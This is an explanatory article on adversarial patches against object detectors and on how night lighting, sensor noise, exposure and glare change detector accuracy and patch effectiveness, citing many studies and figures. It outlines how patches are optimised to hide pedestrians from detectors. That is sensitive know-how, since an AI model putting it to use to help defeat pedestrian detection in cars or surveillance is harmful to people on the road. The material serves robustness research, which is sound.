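# How poor lighting changes the vulnerability of object detectors to adversarial patches

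## What are object detectors and adversarial patches?

An object detector is a computer vision model that finds objects in an image, draws a box around each one, and gives it a class (such as "person" or "stop sign") and a confidence score. Cars use detectors to find pedestrians and road signs, and surveillance systems use them to raise an alarm when somebody walks into view. An adversarial patch is a visible, bounded pattern, usually on paper or cloth. It may look like abstract art, but an attacker has computed its colours to make a detector miss or mislabel objects.

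Researchers have designed and tested most patches in good light, but cameras on cars and buildings also work at night. Darkness could help either the attacker or the defender, because it makes objects harder to detect but also spoils the pattern the attack depends on.

### From image to boxes

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes how the popular detector YOLOv2 works. The network reduces the image to a grid 32 times coarser, and each cell of the grid makes five predictions. Each prediction consists of the position and size of a box, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains an object) and a score for every class the detector is trained to recognise. An image 416 pixels square therefore gives 13 by 13 cells and 845 candidate boxes, nearly all of which contain no object.

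Two filters reduce the number of candidate boxes. The confidence threshold removes every box that scores below a set value. Non-maximum suppression then keeps the highest-scoring box for each object and deletes others of the same class that overlap it heavily, so that each pedestrian ends up with one box. The operator chooses the confidence threshold, and raising it removes false alarms but also drops faint or distant objects. An attacker who wants to hide a person only has to push that person's score below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the person scores 0.55, a drop of slightly more than 0.05 is enough, and darkness alone can cause it.

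*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang et al., 2024) sorts detectors by how many steps they take. One-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD predict boxes and classes in a single pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that probably contain an object, then classify each region and adjust its box. Transformer detectors such as DETR, a newer family, output a set of boxes directly. They are trained to match each real object with a single prediction, so they don't need non-maximum suppression.

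### Scoring detectors and attacks

The standard accuracy score is average precision (AP). A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box enough, often by at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. As less confident boxes are included, recall rises and precision tends to fall. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall for one class, and ranges from 0 to 1. The mean over all classes is mAP. Many papers report both as percentages. The meaning of mAP varies between papers. For instance, Nguyen and colleagues use "mAP" only for an average over several overlap requirements.

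The threshold also affects mAP, so a drop in mAP is hard to interpret unless the threshold is reported with it. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) ran YOLOv3 without any patch and got an mAP of 0.554 with a threshold of 0.001, 0.503 with 0.1 and 0.409 with 0.5, the default for real-time use.

Experiments with a real patch and a camera more often report a detection rate, the share of frames or objects in which the detector finds the target. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the detector fails in the way the attacker wants, but papers count it in incompatible ways. For one attack that Nguyen and colleagues survey, a trial counts as a success only if no boxes remain in the image. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) requires the patch to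 lower the score of the clean image's highest-scoring class by at least 0.25 and to 0.10 or less. If a patch lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.90 to 0.30, a car with a threshold of 0.5 no longer reports the pedestrian, but the attack fails under this rule because the score is still above 0.10.

By that strict count, the attack of MohajerAnsari and colleagues succeeded on 77.5% of images with the one-stage YOLOv5, 89.7% with the two-stage Faster R-CNN and 59.1% with YOLOS, a transformer. This goes against an older result in the survey that two-stage detectors are harder to attack because each of their features draws on a smaller area of the image. But the 89.7% figure is hard to reconcile with the confidence drop of only 0.075 listed for Faster R-CNN, since an attack must lower confidence by 0.25 to count as a success. It seems too early to say which type of detector is safest, even in good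 light.

### The first patches

The earliest patches attacked image classifiers, which give a whole image a single label. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) computed a sticker to trigger the label "toaster". When they put it on a table next to a banana, the classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. They argued that a classifier, limited to one label, has to pick out the most salient item in the image, and that the sticker was more salient to the network than any real object. They expected detectors to be less affected, because a detector would label the sticker a toaster and still find the other objects.

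When Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested that sticker on Faster R-CNN in *DPATCH*, the detector still recognised the other objects in the picture. They then computed a new patch to disrupt both the detector's bounding boxes and its class predictions. This patch, a small square in the corner of the image, cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 0.751 to about 0.01.

This test was purely digital, and Lee and Kolter later found a serious flaw in it. The training did not keep the patch's pixel values within the range an image can hold, so the patch did not correspond to any real picture. When they enforced that range and randomly varied the patch's position, size, angle and brightness, DPatch lowered YOLOv3's score only from 0.554 to 0.396, while their own method lowered it to 0.138.

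The first attacks on real objects targeted stop signs, which all look alike. People differ in clothes, build and pose, and have no fixed spot for a pattern. In 2019, Thys and colleagues made what was, to their knowledge, the first such attack on the detection of people, using a patch held in front of the body. They digitally pasted the patch onto pedestrians in test photographs and measured what share of them the detector still found. They treated the detector's output on the unaltered photographs as the truth, so its score without a patch was 100% by definition. A patch of random noise lowered the score to 87.14%, just by covering part of each person, and the best computed patch lowered it to 26.46%. For a printed version, they provide video and say that it seems to work quite well, but they give no count.

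That patch sits on its target, in roughly the same position as during training. Other patches work from elsewhere in the scene. Lee and Kolter built one that suppresses the detection of objects it does not touch, potentially everything in view. In front of a webcam, it had less effect on objects farther away, and when it was at the side of the frame it could not suppress the most confident detections. The difference in placement matters for lighting because a worn patch gets roughly the same light as its wearer, while a separate patch may be brightly lit when the objects it affects are in shadow, or the reverse.

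Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's full design and its weights, the learned numbers inside the network, and can calculate exactly how each pixel of the patch affects the output. A black-box attacker has neither, but can compute the patch on a different detector and hope that it transfers. It may not transfer. For example, the patches Thys and colleagues made for YOLOv2 did not work well on Faster R-CNN. A black-box attacker can also send the detector many trial images and watch the scores, as MohajerAnsari and colleagues did.

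### Computing a patch

Thys and colleagues' attack on a person detector is a clear example of the white-box method. They first ran the detector on ordinary photographs to locate the people, then pasted a patch of random pixels over each person and ran the detector again. They used the highest objectness score remaining in the image as the loss, the number the attack tries to minimize. They then used backpropagation, the same calculus that trains neural networks, to work out how to shift each pixel of the patch to reduce the loss. They kept the detector's weights fixed and changed only the patch, repeating the whole process many thousands of times with the updated patch.

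A patch's effectiveness depends heavily on which score its loss minimises. Minimising objectness left 26.46% of people detected, minimising the "person" score alone left 77.58%, and minimising the product of the two left 39.31%. Patches that target the class score tend to make the detector classify the person as something else, and one came to look like a teddy bear to both the detector and humans. Thys and colleagues also added two terms to the loss, which penalise colours a printer cannot produce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which a camera would blur. Neither term accounts for the colour of the light falling on the printed patch.

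A pattern tuned to a fixed set of images is fragile. Tilt it, move the camera back, and the effect may vanish. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. It optimises the pattern for its average effect over many random changes of view. In the form that Lee and Kolter use for detectors, the attacker looks for

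$$\hat{\delta} = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\; t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\,J\big(h_\theta(A(\delta,x,t)),\,y\big)\,\big]$$

where

- $\delta$ is the patch, and $\hat{\delta}$ the best patch;
- $x$ is an image and $y$ the true boxes and classes in it, drawn from a collection $\mathcal{D}$;
- $t$ is one random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of size, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{T}$;
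- $A$ is the operation that transforms the patch by $t$ and pastes it into $x$;
- $h_\theta$ is the detector with its weights $\theta$;
- $J$ measures how far the detector's output is from the truth;
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all those images and transformations.

Here the attacker maximises the detector's error. Thys and colleagues minimise a score instead, but the averaging works the same way. The attacker cannot compute the average exactly, so in each round they draw new images and transformations and adjust the patch slightly based on that sample.

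Athalye and colleagues used EOT to colour a 3D-printed turtle, and a classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints and a turtle in only two. But EOT optimises only for the transformations in $\mathcal{T}$. Athalye and colleagues point out that nobody can reproduce the true range of physical conditions without a perfect model of the physics, so the attacker has to approximate that range and hope the approximation is close enough. In their experience, the more kinds of change a pattern has to survive, the more strongly it must alter the object's appearance.

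$\mathcal{T}$ has usually included only simple changes in lighting, or none. Brown and colleagues moved, scaled and rotated their sticker in training but did not vary the light, though they wrote that an attacker would not need to know the lighting conditions. Liu and colleagues varied only the position. Athalye and colleagues added to and multiplied brightness values, Thys and colleagues changed brightness and contrast at random, and Lee and Kolter multiplied brightness by a factor between 0.4 and 1.6. The last two studies attacked detectors, and both changed the lighting of the patch alone. The surrounding photograph kept its original lighting, so a darkened patch could appear on a pedestrian in full sun. Physical models of light came into patch design later.

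### How much light there is at night

Illuminance is the amount of light falling on a surface per unit area, measured in lux. The measure weights each wavelength by the human eye's sensitivity to it, so an infrared lamp does not increase illuminance, even when a camera can record a bright picture by its light.

Many of the useful figures come from ecologists, who study how artificial light affects animals and plants. The values for the sun and for a moonless night are from *Light pollution of freshwater ecosystems* by Hölker, Jechow and colleagues (2023). The moonlight values are from *How bright is moonlight?* by Kyba, Mohar and Posch (2017), who measured an exceptionally bright full moon near Vienna and calculated typical values from it, partly because published figures of 1 or 2 lux were far too high. The streetlight value is from *Artificial light at night decreases plant diversity and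 performance*, an experiment on grassland, and the residential street value is from *Artificial light at night disturbs the activity and energy allocation*, an experiment on toads.

| Conditions | Illuminance (lux) |
|---|---|
| Brightest daylight, clear sky | over 100,000 |
| Sunset, clear sky | 800 |
| Pavement directly under a streetlight | about 30 |
| Residential street at night | about 5 |
| Typical full moon | 0.05 to 0.1 |
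| Brightest possible full moon | about 0.3 |
| Clear night without a moon | about 0.001 |

The experimenters chose the two street-lighting values as representative levels, but real streets vary considerably around them. A residential street gets roughly 20,000 times less light at night than under a high sun, while Lee and Kolter trained on a brightness range spanning a factor of four. These numbers are not directly comparable because a camera compensates for the dark with longer exposure and more amplification, so pixel values fall far less than the light does. That compensation also changes the picture in ways that randomly scaling its brightness does not reproduce.

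## How much worse do detectors perform at night?

A detector trained only on daytime pictures typically loses between 13% and 33% of its accuracy on night pictures from the same collection. When the training also includes night pictures, the loss is often only a few percent. These figures are for ordinary street scenes with no attacker, so a detector that misses a pedestrian carrying an adversarial patch at night might have missed that pedestrian without the patch.

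### The same detector by day and by night

The fairest comparison keeps the detector and the source of the pictures fixed and changes only the time of day. Two studies do this with BDD100K, a large set of frames from dashboard videos, each labelled with the time of day. *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts* (Pavlitska, Stüven and colleagues, 2026) trained several versions of YOLO on about 25,000 day images, on the same number of night images, and on both sets together. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) trained one copy of Faster R-CNN on 5,000 day images and another on those images plus 5,000 night images. Both studies count a detection as correct only if the predicted box and the labelled box overlap by at least half.

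| Detector | Training images | Day mAP | Night mAP | Loss at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7x | Day only | 0.605 | 0.504 | 17% |
| YOLOv7x | Day and night | 0.608 | 0.571 | 6% |
| YOLOv9c | Day only | 0.570 | 0.497 | 13% |
| YOLOv9c | Day and night | 0.568 | 0.544 | 4% |
| YOLOv7-tiny | Day only | 0.465 | 0.349 | 25% |
| YOLOv7-tiny | Day and night | 0.464 | 0.458 | 1% |
| Faster R-CNN | Day only | 0.526 | 0.354 | 33% |
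| Faster R-CNN | Day and night | 0.517 | 0.411 | 21% |

Training on the combined sets barely changed the detectors' daytime scores, which suggests that the improvement at night comes from the night pictures themselves, not simply from having twice as many pictures. Faster R-CNN loses the most in both rows, but Hashemi and colleagues trained it on far fewer images than the YOLO models, so this isn't good evidence that two-stage detectors are worse in the dark.

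Much of the loss seems to come from detectors being unfamiliar with night images. When Pavlitska and colleagues trained YOLOv7x only on night images, it scored higher at night (0.548) than by day (0.513). Darkness itself probably lowers scores too, because the night-trained detector's 0.548 on night images is still below the 0.605 that the day-trained detector scored on day images with the same amount of training data.

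These scores are also generous, because Pavlitska and colleagues kept every box with a confidence of at least 0.001, while a real car or alarm system uses a much higher threshold. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, found that lowering the threshold at night recovers very little of the performance lost in the dark. They ran a small YOLOv10 model, trained on general photographs, on the vehicles in BDD100K and found the best threshold for each kind of weather and light. On clear nights, switching from the best daytime threshold to the best night one raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, by only 0.014.

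Becker and colleagues also found that night changed the detector's behaviour far more than daytime rain or snow did. They compared its curves of recall, precision and false alarms across all thresholds with those from a clear day, and expressed the difference as a single distance. Two samples of the same condition could differ by as much as 0.44. Overcast, rainy and snowy days were hardly further than that from a clear day, at 0.41 to 0.50, while clear, snowy and rainy nights were at 1.77 to 2.36.

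The score at dawn and dusk was 0.43, no different from day. Pavlitska and colleagues' day-trained YOLOv7x similarly scored 0.589 at dawn and dusk, close to its daytime 0.605. So most of the loss occurs after twilight. This makes sense because even at sunset, a clear sky gives many times more light than residential street lamps do at night.

Detection accuracy drops much more at night for some objects than for others. In an older experiment on BDD100K, *Seeing Objects in dark with Continual Contrastive Learning* (Dutta, 2021) trained a one-stage detector on day images and tested it on both day and night images. The detector's AP for traffic lights fell from 0.140 by day to 0.061 at night, while its AP for traffic signs fell only from 0.235 to 0.219. These scores use a stricter overlap requirement than those in the table above. A likely reason for the difference is retroreflection, the reflection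 of light back towards its source, which makes road signs shine in a car's headlights. The baseline for measuring a patch's effect at night is therefore very different for a sign than for a pedestrian.

Some studies report larger losses, but they usually mix darkness with other changes. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a set of Swiss road images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The worst loss was 62.9%, at night, but the country, the camera and the mix of vehicles had changed along with the light. Trucks were also one of four classes weighted equally in the mAP, and the night test contained only 22 of them, so a few missed trucks could shift the result noticeably. The loss is real for someone who moves a detector from one country to another,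 but it overstates the effect of darkness alone.

### What makes night pictures harder

In the dark, a camera amplifies its signal more and uses a longer exposure, and both degrade the picture. Amplification also strengthens the random noise, by an amount calculated in the next section. A longer exposure blurs anything that moves. At 50 km/h, a car travels 46 centimetres during an exposure of a thirtieth of a second.

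Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) photographed the same roads by day and by night for *DarkDriving*. They reduced the camera from ten frames per second to six at night to allow a longer exposure, and drove at about 9 miles per hour, partly to avoid blur. Normal traffic is several times faster, so their night images are probably sharper than images taken from an ordinary car.

Glare makes parts of a night image too bright. Headlights and street lamps are so much brighter than their surroundings that the pixels around them reach their maximum value and lose all detail (clipping), while the shadows next to them stay nearly black. Rain makes this glare worse. *WTEFNet* (Wu, Chen et al., 2025) tested detectors on night images from Guangzhou and Shanghai and found that many mistook reflections on wet roads for real objects. An ordinary YOLOv10 scored 0.478 on the images from dry nights and 0.405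 on those from rainy nights.

Wu and colleagues' own detector gives some idea of how much noise matters. One part of it suppresses noise by separating coarse structure from fine detail. The detector scored 0.489 on the night images of BDD100K with that part and 0.451 without it. The extra layers may have helped in other ways too, so noise may not account for the whole difference.

Night pictures also lose colour. Street lamps tint the scene, and dark areas have hardly any colour left. Wildlife cameras are an extreme case, since most switch to greyscale infrared images at night. Hashemi and colleagues trained a classifier on daytime wildlife photographs to recognise whether a picture contained an animal. Its F1 score was 0.711 by day and 0.073 at night. Adding night photographs to the training data raised the night score to 0.445. The type of light changed along with the colour, so these scores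 are only a rough guide to the effect of losing colour.

Night scenes may simply contain objects that are harder to detect, and none of the comparisons so far rules this out. Hashemi and colleagues came closest to testing it by using an image generator to turn their daytime driving pictures into night ones, with the same cars and people in the same places. The day-trained Faster R-CNN scored 0.526 on the originals, 0.372 on the artificial night versions and 0.354 on real night images. At first sight, the change in appearance explains about nine tenths of the drop from day to real night images.

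A repeat of the test casts doubt on that reading, however. The researchers used a generator that was trained on wildlife photographs and renders night as a greyscale infrared image. The detector scored 0.366, almost the same as before. They suspect that the generator washes out fine detail whatever style it applies, and that this hurts the detector. If so, lost detail partly explains why the artificial night images reach the right score, and the share of the loss due to darkness remains uncertain.

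### How dark are the datasets?

The number of night images in BDD100K contradicts a common explanation for poor results at night, that detectors see too few dark images in training. Mahin and colleagues, for instance, write that clear daytime scenes dominate the large driving datasets. But Becker and colleagues counted 27,971 night images among BDD100K's 69,863 labelled training images, or 40%, compared with 36,728 day images. Nearly all the rest are from dawn or dusk. The largest single group is clear nights, with 22,884 images, almost twice as many as clear days.

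Wang and colleagues list a smaller night subset, called BDD100K-dark, with about 14,000 images, which would be 20% of the training set. It probably covers only the darkest pictures, while the 40% includes everything labelled "night", even a brightly lit city street. Counting videos instead of images can't explain the difference, because each labelled image is from a different video. The labels are also not fully reliable. Hashemi and colleagues looked at a group of rainy pictures labelled as daytime and found some that were clearly taken at night.

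BDD100K has many night images, but they contain relatively few people. In the city, highway and residential scenes that Becker and colleagues set aside for training, night images make up 43% of the pictures but contain only 22% of the labelled people. An average day image shows 1.9 people and an average night image 0.7. A detector trained on these scenes therefore has relatively few examples of pedestrians in the dark to learn from, and most patches are designed to hide pedestrians.

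The table compares BDD100K with other datasets that researchers use to study night driving. Most of the counts are from Becker and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues. The size of ACDC is from *SUSTechGAN* (Lan, Peng and colleagues, 2024), and several notes on labels are from Dutta. "Segmentation" means that the labels give the class of every pixel instead of boxes around objects.

| Dataset | Size | Night share | Labels | Day and night views of the same place |
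|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 79,863 images with public labels | 40% | Boxes, ten classes | No |
| nuScenes | About 40,000 annotated moments | About 12% | 3D boxes | No |
| NightOwls | About 279,000 video frames | All | Boxes, mainly pedestrians | No |
| Dark Zurich | 8,779 images | Part, with day and twilight | Mainly GPS positions | Yes, to within metres |
| ACDC | 4,006 images | About a quarter | Segmentation, some boxes | Yes, roughly |
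| NightCity | 4,297 images | All | Segmentation | No |
| GSN | 2,031 images | All | Boxes, seven classes | No |
| DarkDriving | 19,076 images | Half | Boxes, cars only | Yes, to within centimetres |

GSN is Wu and colleagues' dataset from Guangzhou and Shanghai. DarkDriving is the only dataset in the table whose day and night views match closely enough to compare object by object. Wang and colleagues parked cars around a closed test field and had an automated vehicle follow the same path by day and by night. They kept only pairs of images taken from positions at most 5 centimetres apart, then removed pairs in which something else had moved. This design is close to ideal for measuring the effect of darkness, but the labels cover only cars, and Wang and colleagues used only the night images in their detection tests, so their results don't show how much performance drops from day to night.

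Comparing day and night scores takes more care on datasets without such pairs. *WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of highway work zones, has separate day and night sets, but the night evaluation leaves out buses, motorcycles and pedestrians because there are too few of them. Leaving out classes can raise or lower the average score regardless of lighting, and the paper warns against comparing the two scores directly.

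### Can software recover the loss?

Adding labelled night images to the training data is the simplest and most reliable remedy in these studies. It raised the night score of YOLOv7x by 0.067 and that of Faster R-CNN by 0.057. But somebody has to draw a box around every object in those images, so researchers have looked for methods that take less work.

Domain adaptation trains a detector on labelled day images together with unlabelled night images. Wang, Shen and Lauer (2024), in *Adversarial Defense Teacher for Cross-Domain Object Detection under Poor Visibility Conditions*, divide the methods into three groups. Feature alignment trains the network to produce similar internal features for day and night images. Domain translation makes the labelled day images look like night images and trains on the result. Self-training uses two copies of the detector, a teacher and a student. The teacher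 predicts boxes on the unlabelled night images, the student learns from the teacher's high-confidence boxes, and the teacher's weights then follow a running average of the student's.

Translation can easily make a detector worse. Dutta shows examples in which a car disappears behind an invented glow while its box stays in the labels. Training on such images would teach the detector to identify a patch of light as a car. Lan and colleagues had the same problem with three well-known generators, which blurred vehicles until they nearly vanished. In the tests in *Bridging Day and Night* (2026), some translation methods still left the detector worse at night than with no adaptation.

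The other methods' results are just as mixed. Wu and colleagues compared six adaptation methods on the night images of BDD100K. The best, 2PCNet, scored 0.464 and the worst 0.362, while an ordinary Fast R-CNN scored 0.409 and an ordinary YOLOv10 0.433. The methods build on different detectors, so adaptation alone does not explain the gap between any two of them, but some did not beat an ordinary modern detector.

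Adaptation helps most where initial performance is very poor. *BEVUDA++* (2025) covers the harder task of locating objects in three dimensions from several cameras. The baseline, trained on daytime data, had an mAP of only 0.036 at night. Adaptation raised it about fourfold to 0.143, which is still far too low for driving. Night results can also be improved without any night images. *CD-FKD* (2026) describes a detector trained only on clear daytime scenes that scored 0.473 on clear nights. Its average score across night, rain and fog was 0.111 higher than that of a standard Faster R-CNN.

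Low-light enhancement instead brightens the dark image before or during detection. As a separate first step, it helps little if the detector already handles night images. When Wu and colleagues ran six enhancement methods before YOLOv10, its score rose from 0.433 to between 0.434 and 0.458. Their own system, which trains enhancement and detection together, reached 0.489. It also improved the four other detectors they tried, by 0.053 to 0.062.

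Enhancement can also make detection worse, even when it makes the picture look better. Wang and colleagues ran YOLOv11 on DarkDriving's night images after several kinds of enhancement. The "general" column shows results for the detector trained on ordinary photographs, and the "adjusted" column shows results for the same detector after further training on DarkDriving's day images.

| Enhancement method | AP for cars, general | AP for cars, adjusted |
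|---|---|---|
| None | 0.316 | 0.166 |
| CLIP-LIT | 0.309 | 0.183 |
| EnlightenGAN | 0.291 | 0.093 |
| LightTheNight | 0.227 | 0.141 |
| Retinexformer | 0.173 | 0.215 |
| LLFormer | 0.161 | 0.167 |
| SNR-Aware | 0.363 | 0.550 |

Only one of the six methods helped the general detector. Retinexformer nearly halved the detector's score, although it brought the images much closer to their daytime counterparts by a standard measure of pixel similarity. An image can resemble daylight overall and still have lost the edges and textures that a detector relies on. In the first row, extra training on daytime pictures of the same roads and cars cut the night score from 0.316 to 0.166, so a detector can also become too specialised for good light.

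SNR-Aware's rise from 0.166 to 0.550 is the largest recovery in any of these studies, but it is unlikely to carry over to other roads. Wang and colleagues trained the enhancement method on matched day and night images from the same test field, and split each pair of drives at random into training and test images. The training data therefore probably included daytime versions of nearly the same views as the test images. On nuScenes night scenes, after some further training on artificially darkened images, SNR-Aware raised the AP of a camera-only 3D detector only from 0.134 to 0.148. LightTheNight, which was trained on nuScenes, raised it to 0.176 despite doing badly on DarkDriving, so each enhancement method, like the detectors, did best on data similar to its training data.

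### What happens in whole vehicles?

Besides a camera and a detector, a car has headlights, and many cars have radar. In the same night test on nuScenes, a detector that combined cameras with radar had an AP of 0.435 without any enhancement, against 0.134 for the camera-only detector, although both had trained only on daytime scenes. Lidar supplies its own light, in the form of laser pulses that it uses to measure distance. In *WorkIng*, a lidar detector scored 79.4 out of 100 by day and 81.6 at night. Because of the missing classes, these scores don't show that lidar works better in the dark, but there is no sign of a collapse.

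Crash records show that the problem also occurs in real driving. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, compared cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. The systems reduced pedestrian crashes by about a quarter overall, but on unlit roads at night the institute found no difference between the two groups of cars.

In early 2025, the institute published a test of reflective clothing. It drove three car models at night towards a dummy crossing the road in either dark or reflective clothes. Two of the models hit the dummy in most runs, and reflective strips, which make a person much easier for a human driver to see, did not reliably prevent these collisions. The third model avoided the dummy in all but one run. It relied on a pair of cameras, while the other two combined a camera with radar. Cameras can evidently work well in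 headlights, and adding radar does not guarantee that a car will brake. These tests measure the whole chain from sensor to brakes, so a failure might come from the software that decides whether to brake rather than from the detector.

In April 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued a rule that requires new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for pedestrians in darkness as well as in daylight. As issued, the rule gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. The main carmakers' association challenged it in court in January 2025.

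## What does weak light do to the image of a patch?

An attacker computes a patch as a grid of exact colours, but a detector receives only a camera's picture of the printed patch. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) points out that earlier physical attacks assumed the light, lens, sensor and image processing would preserve the pattern. This is roughly true by day, but at night some parts of the pattern disappear from the picture, and how the camera forms the image largely determines which parts.

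### From lamp to pixel

Light falls on the patch, and each coloured cell reflects part of it. The lens collects a tiny share of the reflected light, and each pixel of the sensor turns the photons that reach it into electrons. The camera then amplifies this charge, converts it to a number and processes the result. The formulas below simplify a derivation by Goesele, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses*, and the camera model in a 2021 standard from EMVA, the European trade association for machine vision. A pixel collects $n$ electrons and ends up with the value $y$:

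$$n = c\,R\,E\,t\,\frac{p^2}{N^2} \qquad\qquad y = g\big(K\,(n+\varepsilon)\big)$$

where

- $E$ is the illuminance on the patch, in lux;
- $R$ is the reflectance of the cell, the share of light it reflects, which is high for white paper and low for black ink;
- $t$ is the exposure time;
- $p$ is the width of a pixel;
- $N$ is the f-number of the lens, its focal length divided by the width of its opening, so a wider opening means a smaller $N$;
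- $c$ is a constant that covers losses in the lens and colour filter and the conversion from lux to electrons;
- $\varepsilon$ is random noise, in electrons;
- $K$ is the gain, or amplification;
- $g$ is the rest of the camera's processing.

Dimmer light reduces the signal from every cell of the patch by the same factor. If the light halves, a white cell and a black cell both produce half as many electrons in the camera sensor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. This holds for ordinary matt paper under even light, but not for retroreflective material.

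*ISPCloak* (2026) lists the main steps inside $g$. The camera subtracts the value the sensor records in complete darkness, scales the colour channels so that white surfaces look white, and fills in missing colours, since each pixel measures only red, green or blue. It then converts the colours to a standard format and applies a tone curve, which brightens the shadows. Under a typical curve, a cell that reflects 16 times as much light as its neighbour gets a pixel value only about 3.5 times as high. The curve is steepest in the shadows, so it also amplifies the noise there.

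Most cameras also remove some noise and compress the picture. *ELVIS* (2025) notes that these steps produce artefacts unique to each camera's processor, so two cameras side by side can output different versions of the same patch.

Very little light reaches each pixel at night. With the constant that Goesele and colleagues give for green light, the formula predicts that a pixel 3 micrometres wide, behind an f/4 lens, collects about 7 photons in 16 milliseconds from a mid-grey surface on a residential street at 5 lux. In *ISETHDR*, a simulation of night driving, Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024) get a few dozen photons for a similar camera and somewhat brighter surfaces. Goesele and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a barely acceptable picture needs at least 100 photons per pixel, even with a perfect sensor, and an excellent one needs 1,600.

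### Why brightening the picture does not restore the pattern

Photons arrive at random. A pixel that collects $n$ electrons on average varies between exposures with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$, which is called shot noise. The electronics add read noise, a roughly constant amount $\sigma$ per pixel however much light there is. To tell two neighbouring cells of a patch apart, the difference between them has to be large compared with its own noise:

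$$\frac{n_1-n_2}{\sqrt{n_1+n_2+2\sigma^2}}$$

The following table uses hypothetical numbers. By day, a bright cell yields 8,000 electrons per pixel and a dark cell yields 500. At night, the sensor captures a hundredth of that light. A residential street gets about 20,000 times less light at night than under a high sun, so this assumes that the camera makes up a factor of 200 with a longer exposure or a wider lens opening. Read noise is 3 electrons. The last column shows the night picture after a hundredfold increase in gain.

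| | Day | Night | Night, gain × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright cell | 8,000 | 80 | 8,000 |
| Dark cell | 500 | 5 | 500 |
| Contrast ratio | 16 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| Difference | 7,500 | 75 | 7,500 |
| Noise of the difference | 92 | 10 | 1,015 |
| Difference divided by noise | 81 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

Gain makes the night picture as bright as the day picture, but it multiplies the noise by the same factor as the signal. In EMVA's formula for the signal-to-noise ratio, the gain cancels out except for a small rounding effect. The grain in high-gain pictures comes mostly from the lack of light that made the gain necessary. Most early methods randomly darkened a clean digital patch during training, which lowered its brightness without adding this noise.

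A ratio of 7.4 is still enough to tell the two cells apart, so a pattern in strong black and white remains visible, but subtle differences are lost. If two similar colours yield 4,000 and 3,600 electrons by day, the difference between them is 4.6 times its noise. At night they yield 40 and 36 electrons, and the ratio falls to 0.4, so the noise is larger than the difference in any single pair of pixels.

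Larger cells can make up for weak contrast, because averaging over many pixels reduces random noise. If each of those two similar cells covers a block of 10 by 10 pixels, the ratio of their average values at night is back to about 4. A detector combines neighbouring pixels in its first layers, so it can probably still use large cells whose individual pixels are very grainy. Noise therefore destroys small, low-contrast detail first and large, high-contrast blocks last.

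Some noise is harder to average out. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues, 2026) describes banding, which shifts a whole row of pixels together, and errors in the camera's estimate of black, which shift the whole image. Night photographs may need to be amplified 100 to 200 times, which turns even a tiny error in black into a visible false colour, often purple, in the darkest areas. The black parts of a patch can therefore take on a colour that the attacker did not print.

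### Automatic exposure, clipping and glare

Most cameras set their exposure automatically, so how a patch appears in the image depends on the rest of the scene. If a street is mostly dark, the camera uses a long exposure or a high gain, and a patch in the headlight beam may be far too bright. If a bright lamp enters the frame, the camera may shorten the exposure, which makes a patch in the shadows even harder to distinguish from noise. In *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems*, Niu, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the same effect in cameras with lamps around the lens, where one strongly reflecting surface can darken the rest of the picture.

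Exposure affects detection even without a patch. In the simulations of *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019), a badly chosen exposure time sharply reduced a detector's AP for cars.

Too much light causes clipping. Suppose the pixels in the earlier illustration can hold 10,000 electrons, and headlights quadruple the daytime light on the patch. The bright cell would yield 32,000 electrons, and a medium cell, which gave 3,000 before, would yield 12,000. Both are recorded as 10,000, so they look identical. The dark cell, at 2,000, still stands out. Clipping removes the differences among a patch's lighter colours but keeps the boundary between light and dark, at least until the dark cells clip too. It also changes colours, because each colour channel clips separately. An orange cell first loses detail in red, then shifts towards yellow and finally white. Darkening the picture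 afterwards cannot restore the lost values. In an indoor test in *Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024), one printed patch lost its effect once the picture clipped.

Lamps also degrade the image of areas that they don't directly illuminate. Liu, Shah and Wandell estimate that lamps in a night driving scene can be 100,000 times brighter than the dark areas next to them, so it matters if even a small fraction of their light strays inside the lens. This stray light, called flare, brightens both bright and dark cells. If it adds 20 electrons to each cell in the night example, the counts rise from 80 and 5 to 100 and 25, and the contrast ratio falls from 16 to 1 to 4 to 1.

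A longer exposure reduces noise but worsens flare. When Liu, Shah and Wandell increased a phone camera's exposure from 5 to 40 milliseconds, a cyclist in front of headlights became easier to see at first, but then the growing flare covered much of the cyclist.

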